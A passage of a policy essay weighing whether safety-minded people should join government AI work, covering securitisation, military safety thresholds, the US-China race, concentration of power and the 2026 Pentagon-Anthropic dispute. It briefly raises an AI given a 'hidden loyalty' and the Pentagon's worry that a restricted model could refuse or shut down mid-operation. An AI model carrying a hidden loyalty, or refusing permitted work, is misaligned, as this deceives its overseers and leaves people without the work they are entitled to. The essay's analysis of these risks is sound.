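His reply fits people who regretted that nuclear weapons existed. It fits the Franck committee less well, because its members objected to a decision about how to use the bomb, which could have gone the other way even after the bomb was built. It also doesn't fit Joseph Rotblat, who joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb and left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up the attempt. The project continued without him. Someone who joins The Project to beat China might likewise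 find that the work continues after that reason no longer applies.

We cannot judge from one wartime project how often government experts succeed, and the decision to use the bomb was unusually hard for them to change. The army could use the bomb without consulting the scientists in Chicago again once it worked. Insiders working on AI may be better placed, because companies release new models every few months, and officials who want to know what each one can do need someone to test it.

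## Does joining feed militarisation and an arms race?

An employee with enough influence to prevent a bad decision can also help cause one. Some critics think safety-minded people can do harm in government even when their work is good, because their warnings about AI help to justify haste, secrecy and a contest with China.

### Treating AI as a threat to the nation

Governments do not respond to dangers in proportion to the deaths they cause. A country complains if smoke from a neighbour's power station kills ten of its people a year, but it may bomb the launch site if a missile kills five. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who set out the theory of securitisation in a 1998 book, attributed such differences to how people present a danger. Someone with authority declares that the danger threatens the survival of something, usually the state. If the audience accepts this, measures that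 normal politics would rule out become acceptable.

Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, asked why states so rarely do this on behalf of humanity. He surveyed ten threats, from nuclear weapons to the ozone hole, and studied three in depth: the attempt to control atomic energy in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and AI since 2014. He found that success depended mainly on whether the great powers agreed, according to the abstract of his dissertation, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. When leaders sought to protect the nation rather than humanity, their fear of a rival outweighed their fear of the common danger.

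Four of his ten cases concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so they are weak evidence of how often cooperation fails. The successes also need a caveat, because the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme.

In July 2024 a critic used Sears's work to argue that Aschenbrenner's forecast in *Situational Awareness* helps to cause what it predicts. The critic counted 31 uses of "national security" in the text and six of "humanity". The Project would be so expensive, the critic argued, that a government would pay for it only if it believed the nation's survival was at stake, and Aschenbrenner was trying to persuade readers that it was. Once officials believed this, they would find it much harder to consider a pause or a joint international project.

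Word counts are weak evidence, and Aschenbrenner wrote at length about losing control of AI. The events of 2026 also suggest that officials can become alarmed without reading an essay, since Mythos's skill at hacking was what worried them. But the critic also makes a claim about how officials act once alarmed, and the record fits that claim better. The June directive against Anthropic's models treated access by foreigners as the danger, although an American could misuse the same models.

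Taking a government job is different from spreading this narrative. A tester can report that a model is able to break into a power grid without saying whether the reader should fear China or the model. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of 25 texts from government agencies, technical organisations and the media, found two ways of talking about AI. One names adversaries and justifies exceptional measures, while the other describes risks and favours prevention through ordinary regulation. Government employees can often choose between them, though the job may limit the choice. For example, staff who compare American models with DeepSeek's will produce findings about a Chinese rival, however carefully they word their reports.

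The critic did not tell safety-minded people to stay out, but hoped they would argue for the security of humanity as a whole. Expert communities had helped win action on the ozone hole, and by 2024 people close to AI safety already held posts at RAND, at the US testing centre and in the British civil service. Safety-minded people might also help to settle whether there is a threat at all. When nuclear weapons were invented, people disagreed about whether they endangered humanity. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a paper that builds on Sears, lists this disagreement among the reasons states built the weapons.

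Even an emergency declared in everyone's name can override normal politics. In *Existential security*, a response to Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether a security policy for the whole species would protect humanity or globalise power.

### How safe a military system has to be

Engineers who build nuclear plants or weapons usually judge safety against a threshold chosen in advance. On one common scale, a protective system at level 3 must fail less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and one at level 4 less than once in every 10,000. They then write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

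Khlaaf and Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies and AI safety organisations have undermined this practice. They say that talk of an arms race and of speculative "existential" risks has become an excuse for rapid military adoption of AI. The old terms have also taken on looser meanings. "Red-teaming" an AI model usually means searching for harmful outputs, and "safety" often means that the model follows its makers' intentions or lacks dangerous abilities.

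To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. For less than once in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000. A red team that finds five faults in a week has done valuable work, but it has not measured how often the system will fail. The trials also have to resemble real use, because a high score on general puzzles is little evidence of how a model will behave when it helps to select targets.

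Khlaaf and Myers West give the example of Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate large AI models for defence. It looked at general capabilities instead of following established defence practice, and ended with the creation of a new unit for "rapid" experimentation. Meanwhile, the Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models had inherent security weaknesses and advised against using them in operations.

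The paper is more convincing about the standards than about who lowered them. It groups companies that want defence contracts with people who warn of catastrophe, though many of those people want AI deployed more slowly. Anthropic's refusal to supply autonomous weapons counts against the paper's account, because the company said AI was not yet reliable enough for them. The Pentagon also argued from reliability, fearing that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation. Khlaaf and Myers West count availability among the properties a dependable system needs, so a proper safety case would have to address both kinds of failure.

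People trained in AI evaluation might help restore the older standards, because they know how models fail and many weapons engineers do not. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that combining systematic safety thinking with capability tests can be constructive. But evaluators would have to learn hazard analysis and test whole systems in their intended setting. They would also have to confine themselves to measuring risk. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis who had worked on the Manhattan Project, held that this is the role of technical experts in a democracy, and that society decides how much risk to accept. A safety-minded official who quietly chose the threshold would be taking that decision away from the public, as Khlaaf and Myers West accuse the companies of doing.

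Training matters less than whether a failed test can stop a deployment. If it can't, the tester may do harm by making an unsafe system look approved.

### Does a lead buy time?

Aschenbrenner defends competition with China partly on safety grounds. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a country with a two-year lead could spend six months making sure it can control its AI, while a country two months ahead would have no margin. He also calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful".

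He explained this to Patel with an example from nuclear arms control. If each side has 10,000 warheads, a side that cheats by building another 10,000 gains little, but if neither has any, a single bomb gives the cheat a large advantage. He thinks superintelligence resembles the second case because a secret three-month sprint might win the race. Once the lead was secure, he would offer China a share of the benefits, a promise that nobody would use superintelligence against it, and an agreed ratio of computing power.

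Patel asked why China would wait for this offer instead of invading Taiwan, which makes the chips, or destroying the American data centres. Aschenbrenner answered that the United States would probably have to protect the data centres by threatening nuclear retaliation, which he had earlier called "a terrible option". This is a serious weakness in his plan, because the lead is meant to give the United States time but also gives China a reason to attack before the United States can use that time.

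A single American project might not even increase America's lead over China. Forethought points out that pooling the West's chips would speed up the United States, giving it room to slow down later. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, blockading Taiwan or trying harder to steal American model weights. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the United States.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 33, a lead of nine months. A merger gets the United States there four months sooner, which extends the lead to 13 months. If China responds by speeding up by six months, it arrives in 27 months and the lead falls to seven. Both countries would then have less time to prepare, and the United States would have less room for caution. The merger increases the lead only if China speeds up by less than four months.

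Even a large lead is useful only if leaders are willing to give up some of it by slowing down. Forethought notes that slowing down at the crucial moment would be politically harder for a project justified by the need to beat China. The Manhattan Project, for example, continued after Germany had dropped out of the race for the bomb.

Some government work avoids much of this problem. Someone who protects model weights from theft can preserve a lead without speeding up American AI development, and Forethought thinks better security would probably reduce racing. Recruiting for a merged project is harder to defend, because the merger itself might provoke China.

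Sears's critic would also put the deal before the lead, reversing Aschenbrenner's order. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy while it alone had the bomb, and the Soviet Union would not give up its own programme on those terms. On this reading, rivals may bargain more easily before either has the weapon.

The 2026 talks between the United States and China offer a little evidence. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. In November President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that both leaders wanted humans to always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no mention of this in the written statements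 released after the talks.

So rivals can talk about AI while they compete over it, and Aschenbrenner's dismissal of early diplomacy seems too quick, though his doubts about enforcement remain. An incident channel might stop a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but neither government would lose much by breaking an unwritten promise. A stronger agreement would need people who can work out how to check what runs in another country's data centres. Patel thought this might be easier than checking for hidden warheads, since large data centres are visible from space and cannot move.

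### Power without checks

A government project could also be dangerous at home. Patel asked what the point of beating an authoritarian state would be if doing so meant putting the most important technology under top-down control. He also thought a country could not undo nationalisation, so it was unwise to rush into it while nobody knew how fast AI would develop.

Aschenbrenner replied that Boeing had used what it learned from building bombers to make passenger jets, and he expected AI companies to return to civilian work in the same way. Patel objected that Boeing wanted its customers' money, while whoever controls superintelligence and robot factories may need nothing from anyone else. Aschenbrenner conceded that he did not know how the benefits would be shared.

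He had a fuller answer on political abuse. He said Congress would control the project's money and should ideally confirm its head, and the courts and the First Amendment would still apply. Developers would build the AI to follow the constitution, much as officers must refuse unlawful orders. Patel objected that American institutions had come close to breaking several times, and that dictatorship had been the norm for most of history.

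Aschenbrenner's own chapter on China supports Patel here. He warns that a dictator with perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police would no longer have to fear a coup or a popular revolt. The same would be true of an elected president who wanted to stay in power. Today an unlawful order has to pass through many people, some of whom may refuse. If machines carry out the orders, protection against such orders depends on how the machines were trained and who can retrain them. Building AI to follow the constitution is therefore a sensible aim, but it works only if researchers know how to do it reliably and the project's leaders cannot later change the instructions.

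Similarly, Forethought's best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad", though it stresses its uncertainty. It reasons that with several companies, more people outside any one project have the skill to notice that a rival has given its AI a hidden loyalty. Each company also has to sell access to its best systems to keep up with the others. A single project could have audits and rules on access too, but its leaders could more easily abandon them. Forethought prefers work that would help with either one project or several.

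This verdict is a stronger argument against lobbying for The Project than against working for the government. Someone who fears concentrated power could still help Congress write rules on who may change an AI system's instructions. Those rules would be most valuable if The Project went ahead anyway.

### What happened when Anthropic refused

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested the legal checks and the power of refusal. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to agree on 26 February, a day before his deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion.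 On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic's model Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

Anthropic sued. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had gone too far, because the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not tell military contractors to cut unrelated ties with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another law. The majority rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation and thought it reasonable to worry about restricted models failing in action (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

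Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In November, Morse predicted that the court would agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*).

These rulings give Aschenbrenner some support, since a judge stopped part of what the president and the defence secretary wanted. But Lin's final order came almost six months after Hegseth's declaration, and the other case is still open. At this speed, much of the leap in AI that Aschenbrenner expects to take one year would happen before a court ruled.

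The Pentagon found another supplier on the day of Hegseth's deadline, when OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three "red lines" for the models' use: no mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. If the red lines hold, Anthropic's refusal may have helped to keep similar limits in the next supplier's contract. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* disputes that they do and calls OpenAI's claim about surveillance "misleading at best". Outsiders can't easily check, because the models run on classified systems.

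The clearest effect was therefore a change of supplier. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The company also drew unusual allies. Retired senior officers filed briefs supporting it in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), as did employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity. A major supplier's public refusal can start a debate that a single applicant who turns down a job cannot. Still, people who think it wrong to build weapons have a reason to refuse even if someone else takes their place.

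The deal also shows that people cannot avoid military work simply by choosing a company over the government. Briefly's *OpenAI shares its contract language and 'red lines'* quotes OpenAI as saying that its own security-cleared staff would be "in the loop". An OpenAI engineer with a clearance may be closer to military operations than a chemist who tests chatbots at the Commerce Department.

### Which work is likely to do the most harm

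A job's tasks are therefore a better guide to its likely harm than the employer's name. The table orders work roughly from least to most harmful, though a badly run testing office could do more damage than a careful procurement team.

| Work | Main way it could do harm | What would reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control and verification | A weak agreement creates false confidence | Ways to detect cheating |
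| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Results make an unsafe system look approved, or help attackers | Power to delay a release; careful publication |
| Securing model weights | Secrecy protects a project that abuses its power | Outside oversight and protected ways to report abuse |
| Writing procurement rules | Broad terms allow surveillance or unreliable weapons | Fixed limits on use and required failure rates |
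| Developing weapons | The work directly adds to military capability and may provoke rivals | Narrow defensive purpose; authority to stop deployment |

For someone worried about feeding an arms race, arms control work ranks first because its purpose is to reduce the pressure to race. Testing and security work rank next because both are useful whether the country has one AGI project or several. Tests of hacking ability need more care than most other tests because an intelligence agency can use the results to choose a tool for attack.

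Procurement jobs are harder to classify. An official who drafts contract terms could do great harm or great good, since Hegseth's phrase "any lawful use" affected every company that wanted to sell AI to the Pentagon. But a junior contract officer would have had little chance of changing an instruction that came from the secretary himself. A procurement job is more promising where the rules are still undecided, for example on how often a targeting system may fail before the military must withdraw it.

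Weapons development needs the strongest justification. An engineer who makes a drone's software more reliable might prevent civilian deaths, but commanders might also use the drone more often as a result. Hoping to gain influence over The Project later is a poor reason to take such a job, because the weapons would be built long before the engineer gained any influence, and the engineer might never gain any.
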